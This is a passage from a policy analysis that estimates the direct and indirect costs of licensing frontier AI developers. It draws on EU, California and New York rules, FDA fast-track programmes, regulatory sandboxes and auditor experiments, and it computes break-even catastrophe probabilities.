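A company can get fairly close for much less. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute over about a year, and Z.ai had spent $216 million. A follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6%, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, fits this explanation. Z.ai's 12.3% fits less well, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

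### What do the existing AI laws cost?

The AI laws in force in Europe and California and the regime planned in New York do not require a licence, but estimates of their cost give a rough idea of what a licence's tests and documents would cost.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the EU's AI Act that was stricter on general-purpose models than the alternatives then under discussion. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it estimated €362,500 for internal tests, €101,162 for an outside evaluation and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The total, about €824,000, was 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundred times more computation, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment. The compliance cost was 1.7 times as high for an investment 33 times as large, so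 it is largely fixed, like the cost of the auditor's report under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The percentages depend on which development costs are counted. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, it put compliance at 0.42% of a €234 million investment, or just under €1 million. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, renting chips for the final training run alone would cost $12 million to $56 million, so compliance would be about 2–8% of the cost of the run, counting a euro as a dollar. Including the cost of experiments would lower the share to between 0.2% and 2%.

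*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) had several leading language models read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work of complying with it. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. Rinehart opposes the bill, New York has since amended it, and a language model's guess is weak evidence. But his figures are similar in size to the Future Society's, although the two disagree about whether such rules are a good idea.

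California's SB 53 should cost less than either. Its sponsors dropped the annual outside audits in the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That cap is equal to what Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's final rules for the largest models by following a code of practice. The code's safety chapter covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which come from 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of that chapter with the existing policies of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Where a company already follows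 a practice in the code, the extra cost is close to zero, but a newcomer would have to develop those practices from scratch.

The table compares these estimates with three budgets. It counts a euro as a dollar, and the start-up is invented.

| Estimate | Cost | Anthropic, about $40 billion a year on compute | Z.ai, $216 million a year on research compute | Start-up that spends $5 million a year |
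|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, highest estimate for a high-risk system | €400,000 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 8% |
| RAISE Act, highest first-year estimate | $562,000 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 11% |
| Parliament's draft AI Act, model at 10²⁴ operations | €824,000 | 0.002% | 0.4% | 16% |
| Evaluations on the scale of Anthropic's own contract | $200 million | 0.5% | 93% | 40 times the budget |

The first row comes from *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which also cites an estimate that the Act could add as much as 17% to development costs. Unlike the Act's safety rules for large models, its rules for high-risk uses have no size threshold, so they can apply to start-ups.

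The last row uses the yearly cost of Anthropic's reported evaluation contract with Accenture. If Anthropic's spending is any guide, the Future Society's figures are far too low for serious testing of a frontier model. A smaller developer would need fewer tests, so it wouldn't have to spend $200 million. But if a licence required every developer to do what the leaders already do, it would cost the leaders nothing extra and could cost a company like Z.ai most of its research budget.

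### Why the small percentages can mislead

On these figures, if only companies that spend billions needed a licence, its direct costs would keep out almost nobody. A founder who can raise $5 billion can raise another $5 million. This is the best argument that entry barriers are a minor objection to licensing, and it is probably right about fees and paperwork for today's frontier developers. It is less convincing for companies below the frontier, or about the risk that the regulator refuses a licence.

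Thresholds age as computing gets cheaper. The cost of a final training run is roughly

(operations × hourly price of a chip) / (operations per second × share of the chip's speed in use × 3,600)

With Denain and Wu's inputs, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs the $12 million to $56 million mentioned above. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly puts the cost at tens of millions of euros. If chips become twice as fast at the same rental price, the cost halves and more companies exceed the 10²⁵ threshold. In December 2023 the Future Society found only two companies above it, OpenAI and (less certainly) Inflection. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the threshold.

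Whether the EU threshold now covers too many companies depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of everybody's defences, a model trained with a fiftieth of the computation used at the frontier is much less worrying, and lawmakers should raise the threshold. If it comes from an absolute ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, raising the threshold would exempt models that needed supervision a few years earlier. Better algorithms make this problem worse, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability and can do so without crossing the threshold. A licence defined by ability would avoid this problem, but it would cover more developers every year, with smaller and smaller budgets.

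Many useful developers never train a frontier model. Some adapt other people's models, some work at universities and some publish open weights for free. Small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to tell what the AI Act requires of them, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), so even working out whether a rule applies is a burden.

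The RAISE Act shows how a narrow rule can reach beyond its main target. The legislature wrote it for models trained with more than $100 million of computing, but Rinehart notes that it also covered models built on top of those. The Act exempted universities' academic research. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill on behalf of open-source developers, replied that most advances come from company laboratories working with universities, and that those laboratories might move their research out of the state or end the partnerships. That was a prediction from an interested party, but the gap is real because the exemption does not protect a university's corporate partner.

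Uncertainty about getting a licence is probably a bigger barrier than the fee. Suppose investors can put $500 million into a new developer that has a 20% chance of becoming worth $3 billion. The expected value is $600 million, so the investment pays, and a $2 million licence fee hardly changes that. But if there is also a 20% chance that the regulator refuses the licence after training, the expected value falls to $480 million and the investment no longer pays. A 10% chance of refusal would lower the expected value by $60 million, thirty times the fee. If investors want a 15% annual return, a one-year delay would cost them about $78 million.

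An established developer can absorb a refusal more easily. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could also sell older models while it waited. But it must pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing power by 2036, whether or not it uses that power, so a regulator that held back several models in a row could still do the company serious damage.

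There is no direct evidence of how AI investors would react to a licence. The closest evidence is probably the fall in American venture deals in Europe after the GDPR.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing

In 2023, after OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against the idea in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They claimed that governments couldn't enforce a licence and that it would concentrate the market in ways that might increase the risk.

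Their enforcement argument rests on falling costs. People who want to do harm won't apply for a licence, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs. Each year, the run needed to produce the same ability gets smaller and harder to spot. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train, but that assumes the lowest rental prices. Falcon needed 384 chips for 60 days, about 553,000 chip-hours, which would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the prices they cite. They thought a licence would gain "a few years of time" at most, even if companies obeyed.

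The number of years depends on how fast costs fall. An ability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years at the image classifiers' rate, but in just over four years if costs fell to a third each year.

They listed five dangers of concentration. If thousands of apps use one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. A job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same software. A few companies would decide what chatbots may say, and their models could shift opinions on a huge scale. Licensed companies could also dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders and so gain still more influence over the rules.

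Critics replied that a licence can't stifle competition if anybody can evade it. But a licence may deter a law-abiding start-up while a criminal ignores it, so both claims can be true of different people. In that case the licence fails only partly, because it still reduces the number of people who build or use dangerous models.

Radio licensing has protected incumbents without keeping out every unlicensed station. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, describes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) how the commission shut down a pirate station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Licensed broadcasters enjoyed what he calls quasi-monopolies and gradually shed their public duties. He expects open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. But the comparison exaggerates the effect on competition, because two stations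 can't share a frequency and the commission has to limit the number of licences, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer that met its requirements.

Events since 2023 have partly supported Kapoor and Narayanan. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If other countries didn't take part, an American licence would delay the spread of a given level of cyber skill by months. But enforcement against American companies proved easier than Kapoor and Narayanan expected. In the summer of 2026 the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without searching any data centres, because it knew which companies to contact.

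The feared concentration has partly happened without a licence. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. The usage figure may already be out of date, because much of OpenRouter's traffic now goes to Chinese open-weight models. Three companies controlled about two thirds of the world's cloud computing. When OpenAI changed how programmers connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly rewrites.

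### Who has entered since 2024?

The lead in frontier AI has changed hands, which suggests that the market is still open and a licence could deter newcomers. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, in March 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place a year later. Customers also move quickly to better models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers slow by its standards and blames partly on a period of weaker model quality compared with OpenAI's.

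Those changes were mostly between companies that had reached the frontier by 2023. They show competition among incumbents, which a licence would leave largely unaffected, so entry is the better test. The number of companies with models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has grown from one or two to somewhere between 5 and 15, but partly because the threshold stayed fixed while training runs grew. Inflection, one of the original two, effectively stopped competing at the frontier in 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

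The clearest American entrant is xAI. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and two years later it had trained the largest known model. It had billions of dollars, so no plausible licence fee would have stopped it, but a long wait for a first licence might have slowed it. The other notable entrants are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Their models have come close to the frontier in quality, but China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

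With only one large American entrant in three years, a licence would have had few entrants to keep out. But because entrants are so rare, losing one would matter. If a licence had kept xAI out and no other company had taken its place, the field of leading American developers would have been noticeably smaller.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

Supporters of licensing can reply that a smaller field is an advantage. With 100 inspectors, a regulator could assign 50 to each of two developers but only 10 to each of ten. There would also be fewer developers who might be careless. If each developer independently had a 0.5% chance a year of releasing a model that led to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one such release in a year would be about 1% with two developers and 4.9% with ten.

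Having fewer developers could also ease racing. Suppose each developer would need 12 months on average to make the next big advance, has the same chance of making it every month, and works independently. With *N* developers, the first to succeed leads the next by an average of 12 / (*N* − 1) months. With two developers the average lead is a year, which leaves plenty of time for testing. With five it is three months, so the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants developers to wait would use up most or all of it.

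The dangers Kapoor and Narayanan describe are different because they come from many people depending on the same model. Suppose any one developer's model has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If one developer serves everybody, there is a 0.5% chance that everybody is affected at once. If ten developers each serve a tenth of users, somebody is affected about ten times as often, but only a tenth of users each time. The expected number of people affected is the same. Concentration is worse only if a flaw that affects everybody at once does more than ten times the damage of one that affects a tenth, which is likely for hospitals or banks that would otherwise cover for each other.

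So the two sides are partly talking about different catastrophes. Having fewer developers lowers the risk of a biological weapon, where one careless developer is enough, provided that less careful developers abroad don't replace the missing ones. But a failure that spreads through shared software is less of a danger when there are more developers.

The racing argument also has a practical weakness, because a few American companies already dominate the market and they still race. Mowshowitz concludes from the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. Anthropic later announced a six-week delay to its next model, so it is willing to slow down a little on its own. A rule that made every frontier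 developer wait would reduce the pressure to race however many there were, without needing to keep anyone out.

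## Which licence designs lower the indirect costs, and at what price?

A licence can treat developers and models differently. Regulators in other fields speed up some reviews, relax the rules for supervised trials, exempt small firms, set themselves deadlines or leave the tests to private evaluators. Each of these tools cuts an indirect cost but can let some danger through.

A tool lowers p* if it cuts the cost by a larger share than it cuts efficacy, but it may still not be worth having. In the earlier invented example, a fast track halved the annual cost from $100 billion to $50 billion and cut *e* from 10% to 6%, so p* fell from 1% to 0.83%. The four lost points of efficacy are worth $4 trillion times *p*, so the $50 billion saving is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1.25% a year. Someone who puts the risk at 2% would expect a net gain of $100 billion a year from the slow licence and $70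 billion from the fast one. Two people who support the same licence can therefore disagree about the fast track.

### Faster reviews for some drugs

The FDA aims to decide on a priority drug within six months instead of ten, according to *The EMA as a potential driver of competitiveness of orphan medicines*. A company that develops a drug for a rare childhood disease or a tropical disease can also earn a priority review voucher and sell it to a company whose drug would not otherwise qualify. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015, or almost $90 million for each month saved.

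That price is one of the few direct measures of what delay costs a company, but it doesn't measure the cost to society. Some of AbbVie's extra sales would have come from rivals, which is a transfer, not a gain to society, and patients may have gained more than they paid. A voucher also doesn't add reviewers, so a faster decision for its buyer may delay someone else's.

Accelerated approval saves more time. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions based on surrogate endpoints, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. In 2018 Julia Beaver and her colleagues at the FDA reported that when a cancer drug's benefit was confirmed, this happened a median of 3.4 years after its first approval. Patients got those drugs roughly that much sooner.

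*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what older Americans gained from 90 such approvals between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for the over-65s, received the drugs early. They gained about 76,000 years of life in total, but 68% of that came from three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer. Only 45% of the patients received a drug shown to lengthen survival, and they gained about 11 months each on average. Another 17% received drugs for uses that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew.

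Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Much of that is a transfer to drug companies, which charge far more than the drugs cost to make, so the loss to society is smaller. On the other hand, the model counts only survival, not side effects.

The tests required after a conditional approval often come late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 American cancer approvals that had been withdrawn by August 2025. For the 23 that relied on trials without a comparison group, withdrawal took five years on average and up to ten. Of 67 approvals still waiting for confirmation, 18 had passed their deadline. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials tend to finish soonest for the best drugs. A late trial is therefore a warning sign about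 the drug.

An AI regulator could copy the FDA's accelerated approval of drugs by allowing release after short tests and requiring fuller ones afterwards. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Even when withdrawal is possible, the FDA's experience suggests regulators may be slow to ask for it. An AI model could also do much more harm than a drug. If an early release brought users $8 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the release would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.008 percentage points (one chance in 12,500) to the probability of catastrophe.

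### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, started a faster review scheme. Companies whose products matched one of five national priorities could receive a voucher for a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. McGovern (2026) explains in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that companies could not sell these vouchers. They could submit data in stages, and a council reviewed the results.

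The complaints were about both haste and favouritism. The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reported that officials had told some staff reviewing an obesity pill that they could skip regulatory steps. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, said the FDA couldn't do its usual detailed review in one or two months. PBS reported that senior officials had contacted drug companies directly to offer vouchers, and that the agency's drug director had declined to sign off on approvals because he doubted the scheme was legal. FDA staff later told the news site STAT that the administration was using the vouchers as a political tool, according to RAPS's *This Week*, a newsletter for drug regulation professionals.

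Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cites a Reuters report that the FDA has quietly shelved the scheme, although the agency says the pilot continues. Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 have won approval. It is too early to judge their safety, given how long withdrawals of cancer drugs have taken. FDA officials delayed two reviews, partly over safety concerns, so the vouchers did not guarantee approval.

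The scheme shows how a fast track can reduce delay but increase the risk of capture. A place at the front of the queue is valuable, and officials who can award one without published criteria can favour their allies. An AI fast track would carry less of this risk if the law required officials to rank applications by something measurable, such as a low score on a test for dangerous abilities.

### Supervised trials under relaxed rules

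A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited number of customers while the regulator watches and relaxes some rules. It mainly reduces the number of companies deterred from entering the market, because a start-up can find out what the regulator wants before it pays for full authorisation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50.

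Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors found in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2024) that companies raised 15% more capital after entering a regulatory sandbox than companies that had not entered, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The gains probably came partly from lower regulatory costs and partly from investors learning more about the companies.

The authority chose companies it thought innovative and ready to test, so they might have attracted investors anyway. If they would have raised 10% more without the sandbox, its own effect would be only about 5%, not 15%. Cornelli and his co-authors reduced this problem by comparing early entrants with companies that the authority accepted later. This doesn't remove all the bias, since a company might apply just when it is ready to raise money. Investors may also have moved money from other start-ups, in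 which case society gained less than the companies in the sandbox did.

The EU's AI Act also uses sandboxes. As adopted in 2024, it required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, though lawmakers have since pushed that date back. Small companies take part free of charge. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines but remains liable for damage to other people. Spain started early and chose 12 AI systems for a pilot in 2025, too few to show whether sandboxes bring more companies into the market.

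A sandbox that limits the number of customers protects the public when harm grows with the number of users, as it does with a bad payment app. But one malicious user with a model that can design a biological weapon could be enough for a catastrophe, so a regulator of frontier AI would have to choose the users carefully, as the government did when it let Anthropic offer Mythos to approved cyber defenders. A sandbox also can't contain a model that escapes from its developer or whose weights somebody steals.

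### French firms just below 50 employees

Exempting small firms spares those least able to pay the fixed cost, but it can also keep firms small. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) measured this effect among French companies from 1995 to 2007, at the 50-employee threshold that Aghion and colleagues later used to study patents.

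Firms bunched just below the threshold, as American companies did at the $75 million line. There were also fewer firms than expected at every size above it, and the size of that shortfall shows how much the rules cost firms that comply. In the researchers' model, that cost is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

The loss to France was 3.4% of its economic output, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. When larger companies hire less, wages have to fall for other firms to take on the workers. If wages can't fall enough, some people lose their jobs. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained because their larger competitors paid the tax. Like the other French estimate, these figures leave out whatever workers gained from the protections.

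An AI threshold could have the same effect. Suppose a licence costs $200 million a year and applies to developers that spend at least $1 billion on research. A developer that makes 30 cents of profit on each extra research dollar needs to spend about $670 million above the threshold to cover the licence. If it would otherwise have spent between $1 billion and about $1.67 billion, it has a reason to stop just below $1 billion. The French threshold affects thousands of companies, but few AI developers are in this range, and a developer whose spending doubles every year would pass through it quickly. The regulator could also phase in the duties.

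### What should bring an AI developer under the rules?

The main proposals use computation, revenue or research spending to decide who is covered, and each measure leaves different gaps.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Small models that reason for longer when used | Dispute which computation counts |
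| Revenue | $500 million a year | A laboratory that sells nothing | Delay sales |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year | Cheap copies of frontier models | Split spending between companies |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers instead of individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics because it could reason before answering, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's failed bill SB 1047. Under such a threshold, lawyers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate synthetic data, and companies would try to stay just below the limit.

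A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid those disputes but create a worse incentive, since a developer could escape the rules by not testing for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers don't belong to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging a laboratory's safety systems or a spy stealing a new training method. A rule that covers the whole company can deal with both and doesn't need to define when an altered model becomes a new one, which was one of Carpenter and Ezell's main worries.

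The sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. It would apply to a handful of American companies. A developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labour law already have tests that treat companies under common control as one, and with so few developers the split would be easy to spot.

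Anthropic's 2025 proposal for disclosure rules suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land. Its June 2026 framework combines financial and computation triggers. It would cover a company only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). A start-up that spent $50 million on a run of that size would be exempt, which weakens the charge that Anthropic chose the lower computation threshold to burden small rivals. But the 2026 duties are also heavier than those proposed in 2025, so we would expect a narrower scope.

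### Can a small developer be as dangerous as a large one?

The research computing bill that Z.ai published was roughly a fifth of the $1 billion threshold, yet its GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since publishing that figure, and copying American models may have helped Chinese developers keep up. Even so, Z.ai's example suggests that a developer far smaller than the leaders can produce a model with serious hacking skills within months of them.

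The answer also depends on which danger the licence is meant to prevent. Large developers will probably be the first to build a model that escapes human control or automates AI research, since those abilities are likely to appear at the frontier. But older abilities could help somebody make a biological weapon, and a small developer may have less money for safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could miss such developers, and suggest that society would then have to invest heavily in defences.

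Exempting small developers reduces efficacy in proportion to their share of the risk. If they account for a tenth of it, *e* falls from 10% to 9%, and p* still falls if the exemption cuts the total cost by more than a tenth. A cut of that size is plausible, because much of the lost entry would be among small developers. If they account for half of the risk, the exemption would have to cut the cost by more than half. A government could keep more of the efficacy by running a short, free test on small developers' strongest models and sparing them the rest of the process.

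### Deadlines and automatic approval

A deadline for the regulator's decision can limit delay, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. Suppose a regulator can examine 10 models a month and receives 15. If developers must still wait for approval, the backlog grows by five models a month and reaches six months of work after a year. If models are approved automatically at the deadline, there is no backlog, but a third of them are released unexamined. Licensing would then be up to a third less effective, though the loss would be smaller if the regulator examined the riskiest models first.

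The FDA already uses automatic approval at one stage of drug development. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plan unless the agency objects. A mistake at that stage usually harms few people, because the first trials are small. Automatic approval for an AI model would make the most sense for similarly limited steps, such as a trial with vetted users, and the least sense for publishing the weights.

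Deadlines alone may make officials rush, though economists disagree about whether rushed drug approvals were less safe. The NRC has met its new schedules for reactor permits, but none of those reactors is running yet. More staff can shorten reviews without the risk of rushing. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, reports that the extra staff the FDA gained under the 1992 fee law improved its performance. The paper also links faster approvals to media attention and wealthy patient groups, so without a deadline, applicants with influential supporters tend to get faster decisions.

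Automatic approval creates a different opening for capture. An official can help a company by leaving its application unread, and nobody has to sign a decision. Congress could also quietly weaken the licence by cutting the agency's staff. If developers must wait for a decision, delay hurts them instead, so officials could use it to punish a critic.

### Private evaluators, and who pays them

Licensed private evaluators could shorten the queue by working in parallel. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, which would publish standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. In return for joining, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models, unless the developer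 had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Competition should make evaluators cheaper and faster, but developers could also choose the one with the easiest tests. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent evaluator's licence, which would remove the legal protection from all its clients at once. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lax evaluators. But with only a few evaluators, revoking one licence could disrupt half the industry, so the commission might hesitate. The legal protection would also make licensing less effective if the fear of lawsuits would otherwise have made developers more careful.

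The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three co-authors, describes a two-year experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new system made reports more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, it can't show which mattered most.

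Judging whether a model might help with a biological weapon is much harder than measuring smoke, so lenient AI evaluators would be harder to catch. Anthropic's framework acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping". It offers two options: government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay them. It would require only that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. Baker Botts's summary of the company's draft bill doesn't mention random assignment.

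| Tool | Indirect cost it reduces | Effect on efficacy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | Delay | Small if the regulator has enough staff | Fair on time saved |
| Release before full tests | Delay | Large loss if nobody can withdraw the model | Good for cancer drugs, none for AI |
| Discretionary vouchers | Delay, with more risk of capture | Loss if reviewers skip steps | Weak, and mostly press reports |
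| Sandbox | Lost entry | Small loss with vetted users | Fair for finance, very little for AI |
| Size exemption | Lost entry and entrenchment | Falls by the exempt developers' share of the risk | Good on the cost of thresholds, weak on AI risk |
| Deadline without automatic approval | Delay | Possible loss from rushed reviews | Mixed for drugs |
| Automatic approval | Delay | Falls as more models go unexamined | Weak |
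| Evaluator chosen and paid by the developer | Delay | Probably a large loss | Good for pollution audits, none for AI |
| Evaluator assigned at random and paid from a common fund | Delay and capture | Small loss if enough evaluators are competent | One strong experiment, outside AI |

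## How far would plausible indirect costs move the threshold for frontier AI?

Nobody can observe the indirect costs of a licence that doesn't exist, so the estimate below is rough arithmetic from stated assumptions. No published study supports its totals. It counts only American costs and deaths.

### What a month of delay costs

A licence that holds back every frontier model by a month leaves users a month behind for as long as the licence lasts. Each year they lose whatever AI would have gained in value over that month. If AI's yearly value to the economy rises by *A* dollars every year, a lag of *d* months costs

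*A* × *d* / 12

a year. Suppose *A* is $290 billion and a new model comes out every three months. Each model is then worth about $72 billion a year more than the one before. Holding it back for a month costs users $6 billion, and four such models a year cost $24 billion.

If the licence delays only one developer, the loss ends when a rival catches up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that any lead the front-runner has is "measured in a small number of months". With a three-month lead, a six-month hold would cost no more than a three-month one, about $18 billion in this example.

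The size of *A* is a guess. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) puts American output at about $85,000 a person in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which comes to $29 trillion for 340 million people. AI might add 0.1% to output each year in a cautious forecast and 1% in a middling one. For an optimistic forecast, Jones (2023) considers growth of 10% a year in *The A.I. Dilemma*, eight points above the American norm of 2%. A month's delay would then cost $2.4 billion, $24 billion or $193 billion a year, respectively.

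Developers' revenue gives a rough check. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $5.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and four such rises would add $83 billion to its yearly revenue. By Hausman's lower estimate, the average mobile phone customer valued the service at about twice the bill. If the same held for AI, total value could rise by up to twice the added revenue, less the cost of serving customers. With several large developers, $290 billion a year is plausible. But some of Anthropic's growth came from rivals' customers, and some from new AI users who would have started with older models too.

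### Low, middle and high cases

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in AI's value | $29 billion | $290 billion | $2.3 trillion |
| Delay to every frontier model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Share of the yearly rise lost to weaker competition | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of the risk that moves abroad | None | One third | Two thirds |
| Cost of delay a year | $2.4 billion | $73 billion | $1.2 trillion |
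| Cost of weaker competition a year | $1.5 billion | $73 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Total, with $1 billion of direct costs | $4.9 billion | $146 billion | $2.3 trillion |

Three months is the top of the range that Amodei proposes between model generations, and six months is the FDA's target for a priority drug. The 5% loss from weaker competition is close to the 5.7% fall in innovation that Aghion and colleagues estimated for France. This loss builds up, because an improvement not made in the first year is still missing in the second. Over ten years it averages five times the first year's loss. The direct cost is what five developers would pay for evaluations as expensive as Anthropic's. Relocation enters the estimate only through leakage, since the resources wasted on moving would be comparatively small.

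Indirect costs could exceed the high case. If licensing cut the yearly rise by more than half, as the 1962 amendments may have done for new drugs, the cost of weaker competition would be more than five times as high. The assumption of a fixed lag also fits a release licence better than Amodei's wait, which would slow each generation and make the lag grow. None of the cases includes regulatory capture.

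### The resulting thresholds

American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed a million Americans would cost $10 trillion, one that killed a tenth of the population would cost $340 trillion, and one that killed the whole population would cost $3.4 quadrillion. The table gives the annual p* for each catastrophe at two values of the licence's efficacy before leakage.

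| Americans killed | Efficacy | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 0.5% | 22% | None is high enough |
| 1 million | 30% | 0.16% | 7% | None is high enough |
| 34 million | 10% | 0.014% | 0.64% | 20% |
| 34 million | 30% | 0.005% | 0.21% | 7% |
| Everyone | 10% | 0.0014% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Everyone | 30% | 0.0005% | 0.02% | 0.7% |

If only direct costs counted, a licence with 10% efficacy against the loss of 34 million lives would have a p* of 0.003%. In the middle case, indirect costs and leakage raise it about 220 times, to 0.64%. Starting from that figure and changing one input at a time gives:

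| Input | Range | p* a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans killed | Everyone to 1 million | 0.06% to 22% |
| Yearly rise in AI's value | $29 billion to $2.3 trillion | 0.07% to 5% |
| Efficacy before leakage | 30% to 1% | 0.2% to 6% |
| Leakage | None to two thirds | 0.4% to 1.3% |
| Loss from weaker competition | 1% to 10% | 0.4% to 1% |
| Delay | 1 to 6 months | 0.4% to 1% |

The threshold p* depends most on the size of the catastrophe, then on the value of AI. The length of the delay, which legislators argue about most, changes p* by little more than a factor of two, and by less if a longer delay also makes the licence more effective.

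The two largest inputs are probably correlated. Jones points out that AI is most likely to threaten human survival when it also raises living standards enormously. The top right corner of the first table, where AI transforms the economy but can kill at most a million people, is therefore one of the less plausible.

### Jones on growth against extinction

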